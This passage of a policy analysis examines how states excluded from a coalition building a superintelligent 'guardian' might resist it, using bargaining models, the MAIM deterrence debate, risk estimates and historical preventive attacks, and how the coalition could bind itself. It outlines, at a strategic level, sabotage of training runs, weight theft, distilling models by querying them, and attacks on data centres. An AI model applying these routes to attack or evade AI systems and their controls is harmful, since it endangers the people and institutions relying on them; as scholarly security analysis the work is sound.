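Staying out of a trade bloc also does a state little harm. Brazil might lose some investment by staying out of an American trade group, but the group doesn't search Brazil's data centres or decide what Brazil may compute, whereas a guardian would do both. The way states respond to a bloc they can ignore is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to a guardian.

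Hedging also depends on having two suppliers of roughly similar quality and being able to choose between them later. Kazakhstan can delay because the United States and China both want its minerals and neither can stop it from dealing with the other. If one bloc had a working guardian, the guardian's mandate would forbid the other bloc from offering a comparable AI. A hedging state would then belong to a group that no longer protected it. Middle powers that understood this in time might stop hedging and choose a side, but it isn't obvious which.

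The American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 is a closer comparison in some ways. The Soviet Union ran a crash programme, with the help of spies in the American one, and tested a bomb in August 1949. Britain, which had worked on the bomb with the United States, began its own programme after Congress ended most of the cooperation in 1946. Most other countries did without nuclear weapons. So the states that could balance did, including a close ally, roughly as Waltz would predict. But the United States couldn't have stopped the Soviet programme without a war. A guardian might be able to stop a rival programme without one, and there is no good precedent for that.

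### The means of resistance

The most ambitious way for excluded states to resist without sabotage or military attack is to form a rival bloc that pools its chips and engineers to build a superintelligence. WAICO would be a poor basis for this at present, because China would supply most of the computing power and the other members would be subordinate to China instead of the coalition. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep meaningful freedom of choice. That is plausible for ordinary AI, but the guardian's mandate forbids a joint superintelligence project, so the bloc would have to succeed before the guardian existed. After that, the bloc's members could still share evidence about what the guardian was doing on their territory and compensate any member that the coalition punished.

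Controls on minerals work faster. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts, and AsiaOne notes that it used its near-monopolies as a weapon in the tariff war that President Trump began in 2025. A cut in supply could delay the coalition's data centres while it was still building them. The effect would fade as the coalition found other mines, built up stocks or redesigned its equipment to do without the minerals, and a superintelligence might be very good at such redesign. A mineral embargo is therefore most useful as a threat, since imposing it also gives the target a reason to end its dependence. American restrictions on chips had this effect on China, helping its own chipmakers to grow, according to an Associated Press report that Science and Technology Daily cites.

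Excluded states could also refuse to provide sites, power or water for the coalition's data centres. This matters less if the coalition keeps its data centres in member states, but citizens there can object. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reported that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested in November against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

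Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and no government can recall them once a company has published them. Such models therefore protect a country from being cut off, as a US order cut off foreign users in June 2026. Every state that runs a free Chinese model also depends less on the coalition's products, which weakens the threat to withhold them. But open models help much less against a guardian than against an embargo, because no published model is likely to match a superintelligence with far more computing power. New open models may also stop being released. AsiaOne reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. Publishing weights makes sense for a country that is behind and wants to win customers and partners, but a country close to superintelligence would have strong reasons to keep the weights to itself.

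Theft could narrow the gap much more quickly. A nuclear rival with many chips could use stolen weights to skip the training run that the guardian was watching for. Even a state with few chips could study the weights for weaknesses or sell them. Thieves who couldn't reach the weights could ask the coalition's commercial models millions of questions and train their own model on the answers. The copy would usually be worse than the original but much cheaper than a model built from scratch. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a state that launched a cyberattack on members would lose its good standing, so theft would appeal most to a state that expected to lose its standing anyway or thought it could avoid being caught. Theft would also be a bad choice for a cautious government, since the stolen AI might have been trained to serve the coalition.

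For most excluded states, the best use of these threats would be to bargain for a place in the coalition. A country that both sides want, such as Kazakhstan, can postpone its choice and ask for more. An excluded state might demand a larger share of the profits, a vote on the mandate or a seat among the reviewers of the guardian's interventions. Like the smaller democracies, excluded states would do better to negotiate as a group, unless the coalition could buy off the most useful ones first, which it would probably try to do. A mineral producer, a country with a large chip industry and a poor state with neither have very different things to offer, and the poor state would get the worst terms.

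The goods these states sell, like the allies' chips, lose value as the coalition builds up its own supplies. A state that settles early may get a generous promise but has to hope that the coalition will keep it once the minerals no longer matter, while waiting for better guarantees may leave the state with nothing to trade. China could hold out longest, but it would also have the most to fear from a bad bargain, because a coalition that broke its word might be able to disable China's nuclear weapons.

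## When excluded states would attack first

An excluded state that couldn't get a deal it trusted might try to stop the guardian before the guardian was working. This would be a preventive attack, made because the attacker expects to be much weaker later. The attacker could fire missiles at data centres, corrupt a training run, cut a power line or murder researchers. Any of these could start a war that would badly harm both sides, so one would expect them to find a settlement they both preferred to fighting.

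The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes can't find a bargain that avoids war. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and a reason to break it. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that war follows when power is about to shift further and faster than the rising side can compensate for in advance. This can happen even if neither side is mistaken about the other.

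### A model with ten periods

Suppose the coalition and an excluded state have to divide a good worth 1 in each of ten equal periods. The good might stand for territory, trade, influence and freedom from interference. The guardian isn't working yet in the first period. A war in that period would settle the division permanently and give the excluded state 0.3 per period, or 3 in total, after allowing for the chance of defeat and losses from the fighting.

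If the excluded state waits, the guardian starts work in the second period. From then on a war would bring the excluded state only 0.05 in each period, so the coalition has no reason to give it more than that. The coalition can be as generous as it likes in the first period, but it can't hand over more than the 1 that exists. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + (9 × 0.05) = 1.45

and the excluded state attacks.

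War is wasteful for both sides. If it also left the coalition with 3, the two would get 6 between them out of a possible 10. A guaranteed later share would remove the motive for war. If the excluded state receives 1 in the first period and a share *s* in each of the other nine, it prefers to wait as long as 1 + 9*s* is at least 3, so *s* must be at least two-ninths, or about 0.22. The coalition would then keep 7, more than twice what it would get from the war, so it would be willing to promise that share. But once the guardian works, the coalition can cut the share to 0.05 and the excluded state can do nothing about it, so the promise would prevent war only if the coalition couldn't withdraw it.

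The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the model | Attacking now | Waiting, at most | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.45 | Attack |
| The coalition guarantees a later share of 0.25 | 3 | 3.25 | Wait |
| The value of war falls evenly, from 0.3 in the first period to 0.05 in the tenth | 3 | 3.45 | Wait |
| There is only a 30 per cent chance that the share will fall to 0.05; otherwise it stays at 0.3 | 3 | 3.03 | Wait |
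| The attack delays the guardian by only two periods | 1 | 1.45 | Wait |

When power shifts evenly, the excluded state ends up just as weak as after a sudden shift, but attacking in the second period would still get it almost as much as attacking in the first. The coalition therefore has to keep paying it. A first payment of 0.55 is enough to prevent an attack, and attacking never becomes the better choice later. So a sudden shift is much more dangerous than a slow one of the same size.

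An excluded state is also less likely to attack first if it doubts that it is in danger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines "trampling" as using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. It points out that America's adversaries may not be sure that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would then trample them. In the model, the excluded state waits if it puts the chance of being trampled below about 31 per cent. A government that thought each of the three was two-thirds likely, assuming the ones before it were true, would put that chance at about 30 per cent. It might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the coalition's restraint would only have to last until then.

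However, these results assume that the coalition gives up everything in the first period. If it gave outsiders only 0.3, no more than they would get from a war, even a small danger would make attacking the better choice for them. A coalition that offers outsiders nothing while it builds the guardian therefore benefits little from their doubts.

The last change to the model concerns what an attack achieves. If it destroys some buildings and the coalition replaces them two periods later, the attacker gets 0.3 twice and 0.05 eight times, which is worse than waiting. The delay has to last at least four of the ten periods to be worth it. (This still ignores any extra punishment for having attacked.)

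The least certain number is the 0.3. If war gave the excluded state less than 0.145 in each period, the state would do better to wait, even without any guarantee. A war against the United States could easily be worth less than that, since it might destroy the attacker. The model therefore shows why a state could have reason to attack, but it doesn't predict how often states would do so.

### Which side would attack

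RAND, a research organisation that works largely on security policy, has studied the problem more than anyone else. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios for preventive war over AGI. They used four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the revised version: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive strategies would work, what they would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. The last includes the expectation that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

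In the model, the first variable determines how far and how fast the excluded state's share falls, and the second determines how long an attack delays the guardian. The third variable is part of the 0.3 figure. The fourth is the excluded state's guess about what the coalition would do with its power.

They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states will probably feel they have time to catch up. A coalition that built a guardian would itself have to hold most of the expectations that make war more likely, so it should expect outsiders to share them.

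The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, kept another finding, that states appear more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is plausible, because a state that already has AGI has better weapons for the attack and less to fear from retaliation. It is also awkward for the coalition, because a mandate to stop all rival projects would direct it to make this kind of attack. The coalition would therefore probably be the attacker more often than the target. But an excluded state that expected to be attacked later would have another reason to strike first.

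American analysts already discuss attacks of this kind openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American officials rehearse a crisis in which they must decide when and how to block China's path to AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. Chinese planners can read these recommendations and may well be making similar ones in private.

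### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some people think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states will sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. They reasoned that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states' survival because the rival may dominate them if it can control the AI, and the AI may destroy them if the rival can't. Sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically destroying data centres.

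They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed. They thought MAIM was already close to the norm, and that governments should make it more stable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics that the impulse to sabotage exists anyway, and that the right measures could turn it into a system of deterrence.

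If this argument is right, a coalition couldn't build a guardian without the consent of the strongest excluded states. It would have to include them, or at least develop superintelligence at a pace they could accept.

Several RAND researchers have criticized MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the main objections he and two colleagues made earlier. They argue that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state might also reach superintelligence before a rival attacked, and then prevent the attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a mistake could start a war. AI Frontiers'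 *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. MAD worked because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to do so. This is a good objection to MAIM as a source of stability, but a weaker one to MAIM as a prediction of how states will behave, since states have made unstable threats before. The claim about hundreds of targets also matters less if an attacker only wants to spoil one training run.

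He thinks that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so there will be no single moment when one state can impose its rule on the others. If so, power will shift gradually, as in the third row of the table, and a preventive attack will make little sense. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and prepare their societies to withstand dangerous uses of AI. The coalition could also hope for a gradual shift, but that hope would be hard to reconcile with its reason for building a guardian, which is that one AI will be able to stop all the others.

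### An estimate of about 25 per cent

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, breaks the prediction into three premises. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack.

| Premise | His credence | Main reason for | Main reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
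| China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does AI research | Even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence |
| If so, China will delay American AI development by at least six months through attacks | about 60% | China won't trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China will fear escalation, or expect to catch up |
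| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | Americans care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Development could continue in hardened or scattered sites |

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the whole chain. The numbers are one researcher's judgment, and Delaney notes that the second premise depends partly on the third, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. The same estimates imply a chance of about 42 per cent that serious attacks occur, and about 17 per cent that they occur and the United States does not back down, which is the figure that matters most to anyone worried about war.

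Delaney's list of possible attacks runs from cyberattacks and hired saboteurs through assassinations and conventional missiles to nuclear strikes, including a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to ruin electronics across the continent. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. Escalating in steps could give both sides time to negotiate, since China would probably begin with a cyberattack and could make its limits clear by what it did next.

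But the United States could also add computing power gradually, so that China never saw a clear reason to act on any particular day. Delaney calls this salami-slicing, though he points out that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would get one of its aircraft shot down over a NATO country, and the uncertainty makes it more careful.

He also suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia can't compete in AI by other means. This seems right, and similar reasoning applies to other excluded states. China could hope to build its own superintelligence or steal the coalition's, but a nuclear-armed state with a small AI industry could only hope that nobody built one.

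### Preparing for attacks, and a game of sabotage

Two RAND papers from 2026 start from the dangers of the AI race rather than from a promise of mutual sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid a disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

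Resilience reduces the motive for war because it limits what an attack can achieve, and it does so without relying on anyone to trust a promise. But it does not improve the excluded state's position once the guardian is in place. A state that saw the coalition burying its data centres might decide it had to attack before the work was finished. The coalition would do better to build the protection early, while the guardian is still far off and nobody has much reason to attack.

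*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In the model, the two countries would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated play or the option of a first strike makes matters worse.

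The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish each other later. It makes more sense if one player might soon win for good and have no later punishment to fear. But when Root adds the growing risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that nobody controls to the game, cooperation to stop the spread of AGI becomes possible. A coalition that convinced China of these dangers might therefore get it to agree to a ban on rival projects, but probably not to a ban that exempted the coalition.

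### Nuclear weapons and what leaders believe

Thirty years after his work on the commitment problem, Fearon argued that the feared shift in power won't happen, at least between nuclear states. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he says that AGI would cancel the effects of nuclear weapons only if it allowed a successful disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. He thinks both are very unlikely, even with superintelligence.

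A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. The defender could make the strike harder with decoys, random movements and communications cut off from outside networks. A perfect shield against missiles would face similar difficulties, and it wouldn't stop bombs that arrived by other routes. Fearon notes that states have failed to keep drugs out, so they might also fail to keep out a small nuclear device.

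North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but nobody can safely invade it. In Fearon's comparison, nuclear weapons turned great-power war from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

In the model, Fearon's argument means that a nuclear state's later share wouldn't fall to 0.05. If its weapons kept that share above 0.22 and the coalition was generous at the start, the state would have no reason to attack. This is the best reason to think China could tolerate a guardian.

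However, the argument applies better to a state's territory and government than to its freedom to build AI. China could credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but much less credibly over a failed training run. A guardian might keep China from ever developing its own superintelligence without doing anything that China would risk its cities to stop. Excluded states without nuclear weapons would have even less protection, though most of them also couldn't do the coalition much harm. Fearon's judgment is also partly a guess about the limits of superintelligence, which nobody has seen. He makes a fair case for limits such as the laws of physics and events too complex to predict, but concedes that he has no answer if an AI could control people's minds.

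Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, thinks that the speed of progress towards AGI and its real consequences matter less for deterrence than what leaders expect. A Chinese leader who wrongly thought that a guardian could disable China's missiles would have the same motive to attack as one who was right. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks that China's leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

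Fearon and Mueller can both be right, since Fearon's argument is mainly about what AGI could do. Mueller himself doubts that war is likely, because leaders usually avoid large risks they recognise, deterrence has mostly worked for 80 years, and China might be content to let the United States build AGI first and then copy the results. He advises whoever leads the race not to exaggerate AGI's capabilities to a rival that already feels insecure.

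A guardian's owners would find that advice hard to follow. They would want potential aggressors to believe the guardian could stop any attack, but the same belief would frighten China. They might describe it as powerful enough to find a hidden laboratory but too weak to disarm a great power. This might be true, but outsiders would have good reason to doubt it.

### Preventive attacks since 1945

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, which gave it the best opportunity for preventive war in modern history. Some Americans wanted such a war, and they became more vocal after the first Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The White House disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, Major General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter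 that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites in a week.

President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in September 1950. NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper that year, had already argued that an atomic attack probably wouldn't force the Soviet Union to surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find the attack repugnant. Eisenhower wondered in 1953 whether a duty to future generations might require war at the best available moment, but his administration formally rejected the idea the following year. The danger to Western Europe was an important part of the case against war, so the allies' vulnerability helped restrain the United States even without a veto.

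In 1969 the Soviet Union was in a similar position towards China, which had tested its first atomic bomb five years earlier. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Americans made it known that they would be concerned about a wider war. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport in September, border talks began in October, and the Soviet Union did not attack. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow meant to attack or wanted to frighten China into negotiating. If Moscow was bluffing, the bluff partly worked, which suggests that excluded states might also threaten the guardian's data centres without meaning to attack them.

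On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet fuelled. The raid killed ten Iraqis and a French engineer, and the Security Council condemned it unanimously. The raid succeeded militarily, but its effect on Iraq's nuclear ambitions is less clear. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before the raid and began a determined secret programme after it. That programme lasted until the Gulf War of 1991. Others argue that the raid caused a valuable delay by destroying Iraq's most advanced facility.

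These cases are better evidence about what the coalition might do to an excluded state than about what an excluded state might do to the guardian. The United States, the Soviet Union and Israel all had nuclear weapons already and were considering an attack on a state that was behind them, which fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that states attack to keep a monopoly or a lead. Japan in 1941 more closely resembles an excluded state. Its leaders knew that American shipyards would soon outbuild theirs and that an embargo was draining their oil, and they attacked a country with a far larger economy. One case shows only that a weaker state can decide to attack, but Japan's government did so while understanding quite well how strong its enemy was.

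### When the target is a coalition

Forethought's plan would spread the guardian's data centres across the founding countries, and Mueller lists redundancy among allies as one way to make an attack less likely to succeed. An attacker that destroyed every site in one country would leave the others working, and judging by the model, a short delay isn't worth a war. This would help only if each site had enough chips, electricity and copies of the weights to carry on alone. A training run that used all the sites together could fail if any one of them did.

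Spreading the sites also makes some of them easier to attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to The Laconia Daily Sun, which called this the first deliberate attack on commercial data centres in wartime. A third site in Bahrain was damaged, perhaps unintentionally. Iran had no comparable way to strike Amazon's buildings in Virginia. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* expects other states to follow Iran's example. The strikes took place during a war and were not meant to stop an AI project, so they are weak evidence of when states start preventive wars, but they show that a state with cheap drones can damage a leading power's computing by hitting it in a partner's territory. Sites in South Korea and Japan would be obvious candidates for this kind of attack.

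A coalition would probably leak more than a single government, so outsiders could follow its progress more easily. MAIM depends partly on this visibility. The leaks would make an attack less likely if they showed an excluded state that the guardian was weaker than the state had feared. But if they showed that the guardian was about to become decisive, they would remove the doubts that had kept the state from attacking, and might show it where to aim.

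Retaliation would be more likely after a large attack on several members. Nearly all of the nine founders already have defence treaties with the United States, and missiles fired at Dutch or Australian data centres would probably bring most of the others into the war. But only the United States and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons of their own, so the allies increase the number of targets more than they increase the coalition's military strength.

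A coalition would find small attacks harder to deter. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation work badly against an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Suppose a fire stops a German data centre for three months, and American intelligence blames Russia on evidence it won't share in full. The American president might want to retaliate while the German chancellor wants a longer investigation. An attacker could choose its method and target to cause this kind of disagreement.

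An excluded state might be able to shut down the guardian without damaging anything. If every founding government can switch off the data centres, as Forethought proposes, an excluded state could threaten the most exposed founder until it used the switch. Outsiders would therefore have several governments they could coerce, rather than the one behind a national project. Requiring several founders to agree before a shutdown would reduce this danger, but it would also make it harder to stop a guardian that had gone wrong.

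If the United States built a guardian alone, Germany, Japan and South Korea would be excluded states. They probably wouldn't bomb an ally, but they might withhold parts, leak secrets or ignore sabotage by others. As coalition members, they would have reason to help protect the guardian. Each state still excluded would prefer that another attack, since delaying the guardian would benefit all of them but retaliation would fall mainly on the attacker. The danger therefore doesn't grow in proportion to the number of frightened states, although a larger number makes it more likely that one of them is reckless.

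The members might also restrain one another. Mueller suggests in a note that a multinational project that left China out might still reassure Beijing if American allies seemed likely to moderate the United States. Forethought's plan requires two-thirds of the nine founders to approve a major decision, so any four could block one, such as a general order to sabotage Chinese laboratories. In the model, such a veto could raise China's expected later share or lower the chance that its share collapses.

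How much this would reassure China depends on which four countries it has in mind. Japan, South Korea and Australia have their own reasons to fear Chinese power and might urge the United States on. Germany and the Netherlands trade heavily with China and are farther from its missiles, but they have only two votes. China would also have to believe that the vetoes would still count once the guardian was working, when the United States might need its allies much less than at the start.

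## How a coalition could bind itself toward outsiders

To prevent an attack, the coalition would have to convince frightened governments that it would keep its promises even after the guardian had made it supreme. One way to do this is self-binding, in which a strong actor limits its own future choices so that weaker ones can trust it. Powerful states have done this before, mostly with their allies, and political scientists disagree about how much it restrained them.

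### Why a winner might accept limits

In *After Victory*, John Ikenberry (2000) examined what states do with the power they suddenly gain by winning a great war. A winner can dominate the other states, withdraw from their disputes, or build an order that they will accept. Building an order requires what he calls strategic restraint, in which the leading state accepts rules and institutions that limit how it uses its power, and weaker states agree to cooperate in return. Britain tried a modest version after 1815, and the United States failed at a larger one in 1919. The American effort after 1945, which included NATO and the United Nations, was by far the most successful.

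Both sides can gain from this bargain. The leader doesn't have to keep coercing everyone, and rules it writes at the height of its power may still favour it after it declines. Weaker states get some protection and regular opportunities to argue with the leader before it acts. In Ikenberry's phrase, the institutions "limit the returns to power". The winner of a dispute can't turn its victory into a permanent advantage, so the other states can accept losing it.

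The institutions are supposed to bind the leading state mainly by becoming hard to leave, as companies, ministries and voters come to depend on them and resist any government that wants to withdraw. Ikenberry thinks democracies can bind themselves more credibly than other states, partly because foreigners can see their decisions being made and lobby against them. He also expects such bargains to be easier when power is very unequal, because the leading state then has more to offer and the others have more to fear.

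This argument may apply less well to a guardian's owners. The leader accepts limits partly to protect itself after it has declined, and a coalition that expected its lead to grow would lack this motive, as in the comparison with Intelsat. It would also have less need to limit its use of coercion, because the guardian would make coercion easy.

Most of the evidence also concerns allies. According to the argument Roland (2003) summarises in a review, the United States created two orders after the Second World War, one that bound it to Japan and the European democracies and one that contained the communist bloc. Glaser (2019) similarly objects that the idea of a liberal international order covers relations among its members and neglects relations with everyone else. States excluded from the guardian's coalition would be in the position of the communist bloc.

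Ikenberry gives one example of restraint that reassured an outsider. He argues that the Soviet Union let Germany reunify inside NATO partly because Soviet leaders thought Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit their weakness. But the Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it didn't have to rely on trust alone. Later events were also discouraging for outsiders. In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, told Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO would not move an inch to the east. Historians disagree about whether he meant only East Germany. No treaty included a wider promise, and NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. The treaty on German reunification did keep foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East Germany, and NATO has largely respected that.

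### Schweller's objection and Ikenberry's reply

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that institutions had restrained the United States. He wrote that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". The strongest state can ignore an institution that is independent of it, while an institution it backs can bind weaker states but not the strongest state itself. Schweller thought that America's allies accepted its dominance because they considered its intentions benign.

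In *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller, 2002), Robert Jervis conceded that an institution is usually too weak to stop a major power that has decided to break the rules. But he thought institutions could change what the power wanted, and what it was able to do, long before then. In 1981, for example, Mikhail Suslov, the Soviet Communist Party's chief ideologist, argued against sending troops into Poland, saying that the Soviet Union had done so much work for peace that it could no longer change its position. Jervis also noted that chemical weapons were less attractive to leaders in the Second World War because their armed forces had neglected them beforehand.

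Henry Nau put more weight on shared political values, which he thought kept democracies from fearing one another's strength. If he is right, a coalition of democracies would find it easier to reassure India than China. Schweller answered that being a democracy doesn't determine what a state wants. He also proposed a test of Jervis's claim. If institutions change states, states should break the rules less often over time, even as the leading power declines.

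Ikenberry later reconsidered his original position and gave up part of it, in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) and in a preface from the same year, which also opens the Polish edition of the book, *Po zwycięstwie*. In the strong version of the theory described in the preface, institutions make it nearly impossible for the United States to break away, while in the weak version it can do so but loses legitimacy and cooperation. After the invasion of Iraq, he found the weak version more plausible. He also acknowledged that some officials in the Bush administration thought American dominance might sustain itself, and that partners and legitimacy would seem much less valuable if they were right. President Trump's hostility to the postwar order showed him that he had neglected domestic politics, though NATO and most of the other institutions had survived.

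Even the weak version works only while the leader needs something from other states. The United States needed bases, markets and votes, but a coalition whose guardian could replace most of what outsiders supplied would lose very little by breaking its word. Jervis's point about capabilities is stronger. A government can use only the tools that exist when it decides, so a coalition might bind its successors by building a guardian that can't do certain things.

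### How credible a promise has to be

The ten-period model in the discussion of preventive attack gives an idea of how much trust is needed. The excluded state gets 3 in total if it attacks at once. Suppose the coalition gives it the whole of the first period and promises it 0.3 in each of the other nine, and it expects only 0.05 if the coalition breaks the promise. If *p* is the probability that the coalition keeps the promise, the excluded state prefers to wait when

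1 + 9 × [0.3*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)] ≥ 3

which means that *p* must be at least 0.69. This is the 31 per cent danger threshold from before, seen from the other side. Few governments would put the chance that a rival will keep its word that high when nobody could punish the rival for breaking it.

A more generous promise needs less trust, while a smaller first payment requires more:

| Promised later share | Trust needed if the first payment is 1 | Trust needed if the first payment is 0.75 |
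|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 49% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 44% |

In every row, the coalition would still keep more than the 3 it would get from a war, so it could partly make up for a bad reputation by offering more. But a larger promise is also more tempting to break. Breaking a promise of a 0.5 share would gain the coalition 0.45 in each period, compared with 0.25 for a 0.3 share, and the excluded state would take that into account.

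The calculation also assumes that the coalition either keeps or breaks its promise once and for all. If it could instead break the promise in any of the nine later periods, and a broken promise stayed broken, the excluded state would wait only if it put the chance of a breach below about 7.5 per cent in each period. If a period lasted four years, like an American presidential term, the state would have to believe that no more than about one president in thirteen would be willing to break the promise.

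Several weak safeguards can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons. If two independent safeguards each have a 45 per cent chance of holding, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one will hold. But if both depend on the coalition's need for foreign goodwill, they will probably fail together, so the second adds little protection.

### Which devices would outlast the coalition's need for outsiders

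The coalition could bind itself in many ways, and all of them might work while it still needed foreign minerals and feared attack. A harder test of each is what the coalition would have to do to escape it once it was supreme.

| Device | How a supreme coalition could escape | Would it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge to respect sovereignty | Ignore it, or declare the state in bad standing | No |
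| Equity for outsiders | Stop paying | No |
| Open membership | Turn applicants away, or ignore the votes of those it admitted | Weakly, for states that joined early |
| Interim term | Let the deadline pass | No, unless the guardian stops by default |
| Outsiders' inspectors | Send them home | No, though sending them home would be a warning |
| Shutdown keys held by outsiders | Run the guardian on chips that the keys don't control | For a while |
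| Limits written into the guardian | Remove them, or train a new guardian without them | Perhaps |

Sovereignty pledges have a poor record when the stronger side stops caring what others think. Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised in Budapest in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia annexed Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine had never fully controlled the weapons, so it gave up less than people sometimes suppose, but an excluded state that abandoned its own superintelligence project for a similar pledge would remember the case. The pledge in Forethought's draft treaty would still help members who favoured restraint, because they could cite it in a debate.

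Equity would give outsiders a reason to want the guardian to succeed, as long as they trusted the coalition to pay. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They had a good reason, but the freeze showed other governments that they can use wealth held abroad only while the host allows it. The coalition could reduce this risk by building power stations, hospitals or modest data centres in excluded states at the start. This would be a larger first payment, which helps in the model but can't completely replace a later share.

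Open membership most benefits states that join before the guardian works, when their money and chips still give their votes some weight. A state that joins later gets a seat on a board that may no longer be able to restrain the leading member. An outside court could decide whether an applicant had met fixed conditions, but a supreme coalition could ignore the court's rulings.

An interim arrangement can give the weaker side leverage if it expires unless that side agrees to renew it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had an initial term of 25 years. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely rather than for another fixed period, which would have let the non-nuclear states press their case again later. All five recognised nuclear powers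 still have nuclear weapons. Forethought's interim term would give excluded states even less leverage, since nothing would stop the guardian when the term ran out.

Inspectors could warn outsiders that the coalition was preparing to break a promise, but they couldn't stop it from doing so. Their reports would matter most while outsiders could still respond by withholding minerals or restarting their own projects. It also matters who may publish the reports, because an excluded state would learn little from a favourable report if the coalition could quietly remove findings.

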